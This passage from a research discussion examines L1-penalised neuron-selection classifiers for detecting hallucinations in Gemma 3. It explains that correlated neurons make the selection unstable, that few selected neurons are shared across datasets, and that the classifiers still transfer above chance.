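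Of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected for Gemma 3 across the three datasets, 19 had activity that correlated strongly (above 0.7) with that of neurons outside the selection. An L1 penalty makes the choice among such neurons almost arbitrary. If two neurons always have the same activity, the penalty is the same whether one has a weight of 2 or both have a weight of 1, so small variations in the data can determine which one the classifier keeps.

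When the researchers resampled the training data, the set of selected neurons changed considerably. The trivia and biomedical datasets had four selected neurons in common, but no neuron was selected for all three datasets. Still, classifiers trained on any one dataset did better than chance on the other two. This suggests that the predictive information is spread over many neurons with similar activity, and that the classifier picks out a few of them. Testing these classifiers on associated hallucinations alone would show whether they detect anything beyond a failure of recall.
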